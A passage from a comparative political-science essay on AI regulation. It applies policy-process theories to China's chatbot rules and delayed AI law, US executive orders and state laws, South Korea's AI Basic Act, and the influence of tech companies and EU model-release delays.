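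The comprehensive AI law has moved much more slowly. In a 2023 paper, Sheehan expected a draft in late 2023 or 2024 because China had built its internet law in the same way, issuing narrow rules for years before the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 brought them together. But the government postponed the AI law, and according to the legal publisher Chambers, later plans moved away from standalone legislation.

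In 2026 officials promised several times to speed up:

- In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).
- On 11 May the State Council published a plan to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated by Sun (2026), in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*.
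- On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promised to speed up the AI Law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).
- On 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised to accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with laws on data, computing power and algorithms, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

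The legislature's own plan for the year, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), is less encouraging. It lists 15 bills for further debate and 19 for a first reading, and AI is in neither group. AI appears at the end of a third list, of subjects that still need research and drafting, which the Standing Committee will consider "as circumstances allow". Xinhua's English summary of the two plans, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), leaves out AI.

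In *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview in China's official legal newspaper, 法治日报, the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng defends the delay. He argues that AI is used so differently across industries that a single law would consist mostly of vague principles, and that China should regulate specific fields first. This is reasonable, but a scholar is unlikely to tell an official newspaper that ministries cannot agree, even if that were the reason for the delay.

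### What outsiders cannot see

Researchers outside the government can read the published drafts, final texts, signatures and annual plans. They cannot read the comments that ministries send each other or tell whether a senior leader intervened, and most companies do not publish their submissions. Sheehan had to use the address officials gave for public comments to infer which CAC bureau wrote each rule. His best evidence on motives comes from conversations with advisers, who know only part of the process and may overstate their own influence.

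The 2023 changes therefore have several possible explanations. Scholars and companies may have persuaded the CAC that its draft was unworkable, or the NDRC may have demanded changes in return for its signature. The leadership may have decided that growth mattered more, perhaps because it feared falling behind the United States. The government may also have wanted to encourage investors. Any of these would have produced a softer text in July, and more than one may be true.

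Researchers can compare the European Parliament's vote with the paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated five months later, but nobody outside the Chinese government can date its ministries' positions this way. Rejected proposals are even harder to study. A failed amendment in the British Parliament leaves a text and often a recorded vote, while a provision that one Chinese ministry persuaded another to drop may leave no public trace.

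Researchers can still check anything a theory predicts about the public record, such as the order of events or which provisions changed after another ministry joined.

### Bargaining below the leadership

Specialists on China have their own theory, known as fragmented authoritarianism, built on Chinese evidence. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied decisions about energy, including the Three Gorges Dam. They found that below the top leaders, authority was divided among ministries and provinces. A province has the same rank as a ministry, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other orders. Anyone whose project needs several of them must win each one over or persuade a common superior to step in. The theory predicts that policy will be made slowly, through bargaining, and change in small steps.

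In 2009, Andrew Mertha extended the fragmented authoritarianism model to people who had once had no say, including journalists, activists and officials from minor agencies. In 2003, for example, cultural heritage officials opposed a dam near the ancient irrigation system at Dujiangyan, a World Heritage site. Journalists took up their case, and the government dropped the project. Similarly, a magazine article succeeded for the delivery couriers after strikes had failed.

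Several facts about China's AI rules support this model. The market regulator signed rules that included a provision in its own field. The NDRC signed the chatbot rules second, ahead of five other departments, and the order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The NDRC's main concern is economic growth, and the rules it signed were less strict on industry than the CAC's draft.

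The model also offers a good explanation of why China has no comprehensive AI law. Each department can issue measures in its own field without settling who is in charge of AI as a whole, but a comprehensive law would probably have to settle that. Dai Xin of Peking University told the legal newspaper that the law should clearly state who decides what. Every ministry with a stake in AI therefore has a reason to argue over the draft, although no public document shows that this caused the delay.

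Fragmented authoritarianism is hard to test because it makes an exception for the top leaders, so it can explain both bargaining between ministries and a decision by Xi himself. A fair test has to establish beforehand how much the leadership cares about an issue. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, to speed up work on AI laws and rules. If a leader's attention ends bargaining, a draft law should have followed fairly soon, but none had appeared in public 19 months later. Either his instruction was too general to settle the ministries' disputes, or the leaders were not in a hurry.

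China's executive is dominant, but no single body decides everything. Private negotiation between departments matters far more in China because it has no public forum like the one where peers and opposition MPs can embarrass a British government. The Party also stands above the whole executive. Its Central Committee approved the State Council's 2026 plan, and the plan of the legislature's Standing Committee requires legislators to report major questions to the Party leadership.

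### Windows and coalitions without elections

The multiple streams framework, when adapted for autocracies, replaces the majority with the leader's approval. China's chatbot rules fit most of the framework well. The release of ChatGPT clearly put the issue on the agenda in China, unlike in the EU, since Chinese regulators returned to a subject they had only just finished regulating. Many of the solutions were ready, and officials made concessions mainly on solutions that weren't ready.

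The CAC was the sponsor, and Sheehan credits it with "policy entrepreneurship" because it spent 2017 to 2020 making itself the leading regulator for algorithms and deepfakes. In December 2020 the Central Committee named both subjects in a plan for legal reform.

It is much harder to check whether the leader approved. Xi's silence on a draft could mean that he agreed, had not read it or did not care, so the framework explains the rules equally well whatever he thought.

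A proposal that failed is a better test. Annemieke van den Dool studied why China never adopted a national ban on selling live poultry, although such markets can spread bird flu and a ban was an obvious remedy. Her case shows that a serious problem and a known solution are not enough to get a policy adopted in an autocracy, just as in a democracy. The AI law is a similar case. Teams of scholars published complete drafts in 2023 and 2024, and Caixin reported another from Zhejiang University in October 2026. The State Council had already promised a law. The proposal probably lacked either agreement among senior officials or a leader who wanted to hurry, and outsiders can't observe either.

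The national mood matters even without elections, and the Cyberspace Administration of China has unusually good information about public opinion because it monitors and censors online discussion. After the face-swapping app Zao caused a scandal in August 2019, the agency issued rules within about three months.

The advocacy coalition framework is less convincing here. Wei Li and Christopher Weible reviewed studies of China in 2021 and broadly concluded that researchers can use the framework there if they allow for the state's dominance. Chinese AI policy does have two recognisable camps. The CAC has put control of information first, while the NDRC, the companies and many scholars have put development first.

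But beliefs are difficult to separate from institutional interests in China. An NDRC official may favour growth out of conviction or because promoting growth is her job. Both camps argue in the Party's language of "development and security". The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, for example, defended the softer rules with the phrase "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Public statements therefore reveal less about what people believe than European position papers do.

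Outsiders also had more chances to influence policy in 2023 than the framework suggests. Sheehan argues this was because AI policy was technical and new, so ministries and state companies did not yet have interests to defend. Outsiders may have fewer chances as the money at stake grows.

### Small steps, sudden crackdowns

Chinese regulators acted on AI in 2019, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025, mostly in moderate steps and often by extending existing rules. This differs from the long neglect and sudden overreaction that the budget studies suggested for autocracies. The difference may be partly because these rules concern online speech, which the state watches closely. Officials may learn much more slowly about problems inside companies, such as a dangerous capability that a developer does not disclose.

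China's policy toward the same companies as businesses changed far more abruptly. After years of encouragement, the government halted the stock market launch of Ant Group in late 2020, fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion and destroyed most of the private tutoring industry. Punctuated equilibrium theory fits that crackdown well. Both patterns existed in the same political system, so regime type alone cannot explain the difference.

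Veto player theory predicts quick change under a united leadership, which fits the chatbot rules but not the AI law. Treating the ministries as veto players makes the theory fit what happened in 2023, when the CAC wanted strict rules, the NDRC probably wanted milder ones, and the result was in between. But the other signatories could not formally block the CAC, which can legally issue measures alone and has often done so. It sought their agreement because they would help to enforce the rules.

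### Rules that encourage the industry

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang doubts that restraint is the main purpose of the rules. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that the chatbot rules and similar local laws give the public little protection. She thinks they are valuable because they assure companies, investors and local governments that the leadership supports AI, and help them coordinate. The final 2023 text of the chatbot rules supports her reading, since it added provisions on promoting innovation and sharing computing power and dropped the draft's fines.

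Her argument works less well for political content, where the rules clearly restrain companies. Companies would not need hundreds of test questions about what their models must refuse to discuss if the rules were only meant to reassure them. The Carnegie Endowment, which also sees a turn towards growth in 2023, calls the resulting requirements "still highly burdensome". Zhang is probably right that the state is lenient about harms such as unreliable medical advice, and much less so about speech that threatens the Party.

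The Carnegie Endowment attributes the timing to a cycle in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and relax it when they feel weak. The strict rules on algorithms and deep synthesis came during a period of confidence, after the economy grew 8.4% in 2021. By the time of the chatbot rules, growth had fallen to 3.1% and youth unemployment had reached 21.3%. Institutions and constitutions barely changed in between, so this account includes a changing factor that an institutional explanation lacks.

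It rests on only a few turning points, however, and gives no clear prediction for the present. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, the leadership has become more confident about AI while the economy has remained weak. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the two had not moved in opposite directions since 2017. The comprehensive law will be a useful test, because a strict law passed in a weak economy would suggest that confidence in the technology matters more, while one devoted mainly to promoting the industry would support Zhang.

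## What does the presidential system of the United States add to the comparison?

A US president can act on AI without a vote in the legislature, as the Chinese departments did when they wrote the chatbot rules. But he cannot cancel a state law, and the next president may reverse his policies. Since 2023, Biden and Trump have both governed AI mainly by executive order. Congress has passed no general AI law, and the rules that bind developers have come from the states.

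| Date | Measure | Whose consent it needed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order on AI safety | The president | Revoked in January 2025 |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Both houses of the state legislature and the governor | Vetoed |
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI rules | Both houses of Congress and the president | Struck out by the Senate |
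| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Both houses of the state legislature and the governor | In force |
| December 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | The president | In force, but cannot cancel a state law |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Both houses of the state legislature and the governor | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| June 2026 | Trump's order on frontier models | The president | In force, but voluntary for companies |

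### A year of federal reporting

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) counts more than 100 tasks in it for over 50 federal bodies. Most of the tasks were to write guidance or reports. *Barreling Towards “Significant Misalignment”* (Podnar, Marolda and Lund, 2025) finds only one rule that bound companies, and it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence.

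The order (Federal Register, 2023) used that old law to require developers to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of tests in which they tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, presumably because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order did not let officials stop a release.

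Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it between an order on vaccinating federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. According to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*, Trump's order revoked 67 of Biden's orders, more than any earlier order had revoked at once. The AI order had lasted just under 15 months. Its reporting duty, which the commerce secretary had 90 days to impose, had lasted about a year.

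A federal regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and defend the change in court. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning the reporting duty into a regulation, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

Agencies had also done a lot of work under the order, and revoking it did not undo that work. Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed officials to review all of the work and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. Some of it survived. Biden's AI Safety Institute, for example, was renamed in June 2025 and kept testing models, much as Britain's institute did under Labour.

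### How a ban on state laws lost by 99 to 1

In 2025 Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, and some of them wanted to stop the states from regulating AI. They put a ten-year ban in the president's budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills by a simple majority rather than the usual 60 votes. The House passed the bill, with the ban in it, by one vote in May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the bill contained the ban.

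Senate rules require everything in a budget bill to concern the budget, so sponsors of the moratorium on state AI laws tied it to federal broadband subsidies, which states would lose access to if they kept enforcing those laws. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement from its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, put the amount at stake at $42 billion and listed 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

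*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes the last weekend before the ban was removed. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to cut it to five years and exempt laws protecting children and musicians. Cruz said that Trump had called this "a terrific agreement". Blackburn then withdrew her support and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate deleted it after four in the morning on 1 July. Cruz voted for deletion, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep the provision.

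The ban on state AI laws had a better chance than the vote to delete it suggests. Republicans had 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted for deletion, four Republican defections were enough. Once four were certain, the other Republicans had little reason to join the losing side. The rest of the bill passed the same day by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Republican leaders could therefore hold enough of their party together to pass tax cuts but not to keep the ban, even though the president had apparently endorsed it. A split like that would be unusual in Britain's parliamentary system.

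### California tries twice

California's legislature had already passed a strict bill, SB 1047, which required developers of the largest models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024, and it went through ten major revisions, according to Chun and colleagues. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante in a European database of media law.

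The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill even though he is also a Democrat and his party held more than two thirds of the seats in both houses. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He added that a law for California alone might still be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but the bill had passed the Assembly with six votes fewer than that.

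Newsom then asked a group of academics for a report, and Wiener wrote a new bill based on it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) lists its main provisions: large developers must publish a safety framework, frontier developers can report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and whistleblowers get protection. The state's attorney general can seek penalties. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do about risk, whereas SB 1047 would have told them what to do. It still uses training computation to determine which models it covers, an approach Newsom had criticised in 2024.

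New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

### Washington in December 2026

Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried to attach the ban to the annual defence bill late in 2025 and failed again. Trump signed his order against state laws on 11 December. It works indirectly, through lawsuits and conditions on federal money. The first clear result came in 2026, when the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported. The order evidently did not deter Hochul, who signed New York's law about a week after it was issued.

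Trump's own approach to the most capable models is voluntary. He postponed a broader order that he had planned to sign on 21 May 2026, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are covered. Under one clause, the section cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

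Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Biden's order required companies to report test results, while Trump's invites them to hand over the model itself. Neither president could have required companies to get a licence without a new law.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government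 block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

None of these had become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027, with Trump still in office. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

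### Why 2023 gave an order and no statute

The multiple streams framework should explain the United States best, since Kingdon developed it by studying policymaking in Washington. In 2023 the policy window for AI legislation was very wide. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May that the government should license powerful models. In September a Democratic and a Republican senator published an outline of a licensing law. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners that autumn.

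The House had a Republican majority, and for three weeks in October 2023 it had no speaker and could pass nothing. It elected one on 25 October, and Biden signed his executive order on AI five days later. In May 2024, six months before the presidential election, Schumer's group published its conclusions, which called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left regulation to the committees.

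The United States produced an executive order on AI but no law, which fits the prediction that a proposal needs a longer policy window where several independent bodies must agree. An order suits a short window because the president both sponsors it and decides on it, so it needs no second coupling to be adopted. But this prediction comes from the later European revisions of Kingdon's framework. Kingdon's own version explains why AI reached the agenda in 2023 but explains little about why it left without a law.

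The number of consents a law needs cannot fully explain the outcome either. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. The House passed it 409 to 2, and it was signed less than a year after it was introduced, although it had to pass the same chambers as any licensing law. The difference was probably in the policy stream, because nearly everyone accepted an obvious remedy for fake images, while specialists were still arguing in 2023 about whether to license models, test them or wait.

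California's two attempts at an AI law support this reading. The sponsor and the legislative majority were the same in 2024 and 2025, but in between, a group of respected experts told the governor what a sensible law would contain. This was a one-year version of the process Kingdon calls "softening up."

### Did the fight move to the states?

In punctuated equilibrium theory, people who are losing in one venue take their case to another. Blackburn described the move to the states in nearly those terms when she told the Senate that Congress had been unable to legislate on new technology but the states had done so. Newsom's office likewise presented SB 53 as filling a gap that the federal government had left.

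The AI case only partly resembles nuclear power. Campaigners against reactors were trying to break a group of insiders' control over an established policy, whereas state legislators acted on AI when no comparable federal policy existed. Opponents of the state rules did the more typical venue shopping. Companies that faced those rules complained to Congress, and when Congress refused, supporters of the ban turned to the president and the courts.

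State AI laws do seem to have affected bargaining in Congress. They gave technology companies a reason to want a federal law, which gave the companies' critics something to bargain with. In 2025 the campaigner Jim Steyer complained that the proposed ban on state AI laws offered "nothing in return at the federal level", but the Senate draft of September 2026 offered a lot.

### Two parties and a status quo that moved

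Under veto player theory, federal AI laws should pass only when both parties support them, and that is what happened. Policy should also change easily wherever a president can act alone, as it did when Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The failure of the proposed ban on state AI laws is harder to explain by the 60-vote rule, because the ban needed only a simple majority. Tsebelis's account still covers it, since he counts the House and the Senate as separate veto players even when one party controls both.

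His theory also suggests why state laws might make a federal one harder to pass. Suppose again that strictness runs from 0 to 10, and that the Republicans whose votes a bill needs want 1 while the Democrats want 7. If no rule exists anywhere, both sides prefer a law between 1 and 2 to nothing. But if California adopts a rule of 4, and developers follow it nationwide because they release the same model everywhere, Republicans will reject any federal law stricter than 4 and Democrats will reject any weaker one, so no federal law can satisfy both.

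Bargaining over a second subject can break the deadlock. Companies benefit from a single national rule even if it is no weaker than California's, so Democrats can demand concessions in return for one. Both 2026 drafts offered to override state laws, which is the part companies wanted. But the example also implies that a weak federal law was possible in 2023, and none passed. Perhaps enough Republicans wanted no rule at all to block one, but we can only guess at individual senators' positions on a bill that never came to a vote.

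The advocacy coalition framework fits the United States better than Britain in one respect. A change of governing party reversed federal policy on the first day, as the framework predicts. Its account of beliefs is less useful for explaining the alliance that defeated the ban, which included both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Heritage was presumably moved more by states' rights, and the Center by consumer protection. The alliance looks like one of the coalitions of convenience that Ingold and her colleagues expect in a young field.

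### South Korea passes a law in the middle of a crisis

If presidential government itself produced this pattern of orders, repeals and deadlock, South Korea should show it too. South Koreans elect their president separately from their legislature, the National Assembly, and the president can veto bills. In 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol was in open conflict with the opposition-controlled Assembly and had vetoed more than 20 of its bills.

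On 3 December 2024 Yoon declared martial law, and within hours the Assembly voted to end it. It impeached him on 14 December. Twelve days later it passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

The law combined 19 bills. An Assembly subcommittee had already merged seven earlier bills in February 2023, but they lapsed when that Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The solution was therefore ready well before the vote, as the multiple streams framework requires. Yoon's removal does not seem to have opened the policy window, because the responsible committee had approved the bill a week before he declared martial law.

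The Act requires companies to label AI-generated content, sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring, and sets safety requirements for models above a computing threshold. The government sets that threshold by decree, at 10^26 operations. The penalties are light, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced it would not impose any for at least the first year. Much of the Act promotes the industry, which helps explain why almost nobody voted against it.

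Lee Jae-myung, from the party that had opposed Yoon, won South Korea's presidency in June 2025, and the country's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule in January 2026. In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on taking office. The comparison suggests that statutes are more likely than executive orders to survive a change of president, although the Korean law was never likely to be repealed because both main parties had voted for it.

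South Korea's Assembly has one chamber, and its party leaders can usually deliver their members' votes, so a bill needs the support of fewer people than in the United States. South Korean provinces cannot write their own AI laws as California can, so people who want regulation have to seek it nationally. A single country is too little evidence to tell which of these differences matters most, but a separately elected president was evidently not enough to prevent a law.

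## Could company power or foreign pressure explain more than domestic institutions?

South Korea and the United States both elect their presidents separately from the legislature, but only South Korea has passed an AI law, so the form of government cannot be the whole explanation. Other possible explanations are the power of the companies that build AI models, whether a country has such companies, and what other governments do. These explanations compete with the policy process theories only if they predict the outcome regardless of a country's institutions. If they explain only what ministers or legislators wanted, they add something the theories leave out. Tsebelis's veto player theory, for example, depends on the veto players' preferences but doesn't explain where those preferences come from.

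### Companies in every stream

Later scholars added a technology stream to Kingdon's framework for the people who develop and promote an invention. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) argue in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* that a few large companies now lead this stream, mainly to serve their own interests. In their account, the release of ChatGPT was a focusing event that concentrated power further in these companies.

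Khanal and colleagues explain on a poster about the article how this works in Kingdon's original streams. In the problem stream, the companies hire leading researchers, fund university research, and run the platforms and advertising on which news publishers depend. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, a Danish summary of the article, repeats the article's example of Google dismissing Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had warned about the risks of large language models. In the policy stream, governments already use the companies' infrastructure, so remedies that rely on it look cheaper and more feasible. In the politics stream, the companies lobby, give money to politicians and hire former officials.

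The poster concludes that Kingdon's three streams are no longer independent. This is a more serious objection to Kingdon than Dudley's point that Ken Livingstone was active in all three streams over a single local policy. If the same few companies help to define the problem, supply the solution and fund the politicians, they may hardly need a policy window.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026), in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, go further and describe "super" entrepreneurs that work in all the streams, at every stage from agenda-setting to evaluation, and in many policy fields at once. They present this as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model that real companies only approximate. They also say that the effects remain "contingent and mediated by institutional and political constraints". By their own account, then, company power works through institutions and does not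 replace them.

### Spending and winning

The evidence in this research (research funding, advertising, lobbying budgets, officials who change jobs) measures how much companies invest in influence, not what they get for it. To show that companies changed a decision, a researcher needs a record of what they wanted beforehand and some reason to think that officials would otherwise have decided differently. An ideal type can only be judged by its usefulness, but the claim that companies have unprecedented influence can be tested. It would be false if large companies wanted the same thing, spent heavily to get it and kept losing.

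American politics has come close to that test twice. The first defeat came in 2025, when the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws. The second came in the 2026 congressional elections, when super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, tried to stop state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed for them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI and the investment firm a16z among the super PACs' backers.

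*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races it counted with a result by 4 November. Across all twelve, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals combine cryptocurrency and AI money, but *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom the AI groups backed also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the result to voters' anger about data centres.

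These losses do not prove that the money was wasted. It was a good year for Democrats generally, and most of the races the groups spent on were for safe seats, whose winners now have a reason to be grateful. Legislators may also avoid the subject for fear of being targeted next, which would not show up in the results. But companies that could shape public opinion at will would not have lost so many of the races they cared about most.

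China is even harder for the theory to explain. In an interview about the 2026 paper, the National University of Singapore lists Alibaba with Microsoft, Google's parent company and Nvidia as firms with this kind of reach. Yet Alibaba could not stop the Chinese government's crackdown on it and its affiliate Ant Group.

It is also unclear which companies should count as Big Tech. Khanal and colleagues define Big Tech by its ownership of digital platforms that gain value as more people use them. Mistral owned no such platform when it helped change the French government's position on the AI Act. AI developers also sometimes disagree. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before the governor signed it, while other technology companies opposed it.

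This research is still valuable. Kingdon's focusing events mostly happen to governments, whereas OpenAI chose when to release ChatGPT. Companies also know more than anyone else about what their models can do, which gives them influence over what officials consider feasible. But the research neglects the route that influence takes. *Platform lobbying*, a study of how online platforms tried to influence the EU's Digital Services Act between 2019 and 2022, makes a similar criticism of current research on how platform companies influence policy. A company in Brussels can look for a sympathetic government in the Council after losing in Parliament. In London it has to persuade a few ministers, and in Beijing it can only suggest changes to a ministry.

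### Power without lobbying

Companies may also influence governments without asking for anything. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments avoid rules that might discourage investment because they need the jobs and growth it brings. Araz Taeihagh, a co-author of both papers on Big Tech, told NUS that AI-related investment accounted for about half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. He had expected more clashes between governments and technology companies, but found "symbiosis".

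Späth and Molinero Junior's *Infrastructural Capture* (2025) describes a loop in which the US government's reliance on Big Tech companies for core functions makes further reliance more likely. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), however, describes the relationship as both close and conflictual.

Lindblom's argument predicts that the places with most to lose will regulate least. The table checks this against the systems in the comparison.

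| System | Industrial position | Binding rules for developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Home of most leading developers | None |
| California | Home of several of the leading developers | Yes, mostly on disclosure |
| China | Home of the strongest developers outside the United States | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| EU | Home of Mistral, but relies mainly on American models | Yes, with fines |
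| UK | Has major laboratories, but foreign companies own the most important one | None |

California, China and the US federal government all have AI developers in their jurisdictions, but only California and China have adopted rules. The EU and Britain both depend on foreign developers, but the EU has the strictest law and Britain has none. Industrial position by itself therefore predicts very little about whether a government adopts rules. It better explains the content of the rules, since both California and China softened theirs before adopting them.

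Company power also helps to explain changes that institutions cannot. Germany resisted obligations on foundation models in 2023, when Aleph Alpha hoped to become a leading developer. The company moved away from that goal in 2024, and in 2026 the chancellor fought instead for machinery makers, of which Germany has many. Germany's voting power in the Council stayed the same throughout.

### How often do companies hold back their models?

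Britain's business secretary said he rejected a testing law because Britain might lose access to the best models. Europe does depend on foreign AI. CFG, a Brussels think tank, estimates that Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. CEPS (2026), another Brussels think tank, observes that the open-source models Europe uses come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories, and that Europe has little influence over them.

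The best evidence on how often AI companies delay or withhold models is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares when each model became available in the United States, the EU and the UK. The companies delayed or never released 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK.

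The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. The total apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. The sources included explanations from companies, which would rather blame a regulator than admit that a product was not ready.

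Several details weaken the case for treating the figures as a warning against AI laws:

- The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. Figueiredo (2026) made this the headline of her report, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.
- Britain's 7% arose without any AI law. The country inherited its data protection rules from the EU.
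- Meta was responsible for a large share of the problem. It delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.
- British users never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on a widely used index of capabilities. EU users waited once, for 71 days, to use Claude 3 Opus on the web, although developers could already build on it.
- Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

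In October, Smith argued against the British clause on AI incidents, citing the 7% as evidence that regulation was already delaying access to frontier models. That is true of the eight years as a whole, but data from the most recent months suggest the opposite.

The study cannot establish what effect an AI law would have, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the data ended and were not yet enforceable. Repeating the comparison for releases after August 2026 would be a much better test. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should consider the risk of delay when they design AI rules, which is a modest and fair conclusion.

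American policy may now matter more than European law. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its general-purpose model Fable and a version of its more restricted model Mythos that it had given to selected partners. This would have happened whether or not Britain had a testing law.

Ministers, though, act on their fears rather than on a dataset. Dependence plausibly restrains governments whose markets companies could do without. A developer that left the EU would lose access to about 450 million people, while one that left Britain would lose access to about 70 million. This argument fits both cases, but two cases are weak evidence for it. Veto player theorists could use it to help explain preferences, including why the only veto player in Britain might not want a law.

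### Does the world copy Brussels?

Market size is also central to the "Brussels effect", Anu Bradford's term for the EU's ability to set standards beyond its borders. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes two forms. In the *de jure* form, other governments use an EU law as a template, as Brazil did with the EU's data protection law. In the *de facto* form, companies apply the EU's rules everywhere because this is cheaper than running separate versions.

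The Brussels effect requires a large market, regulators who are able and willing to set strict standards, customers whom companies cannot easily replace, and a product that is hard to vary by market. Crum doubts that AI meets the last condition. Developers can adapt an AI application to each country, as they already do with many phone apps, and users can replace one model with another more easily than they can leave a social network. He also thinks the AI Act is hard to copy because it contains few concrete standards, leaves much to later procedures, and combines mostly national supervision of high-risk uses with central supervision of general-purpose models.

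He prefers a theory that Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call experimentalist governance. It applies when several governments share broad goals but nobody knows which instruments will work. Each government tries its own, watches the others and copies selectively. Their rules may become more alike over time or stay different where circumstances differ.

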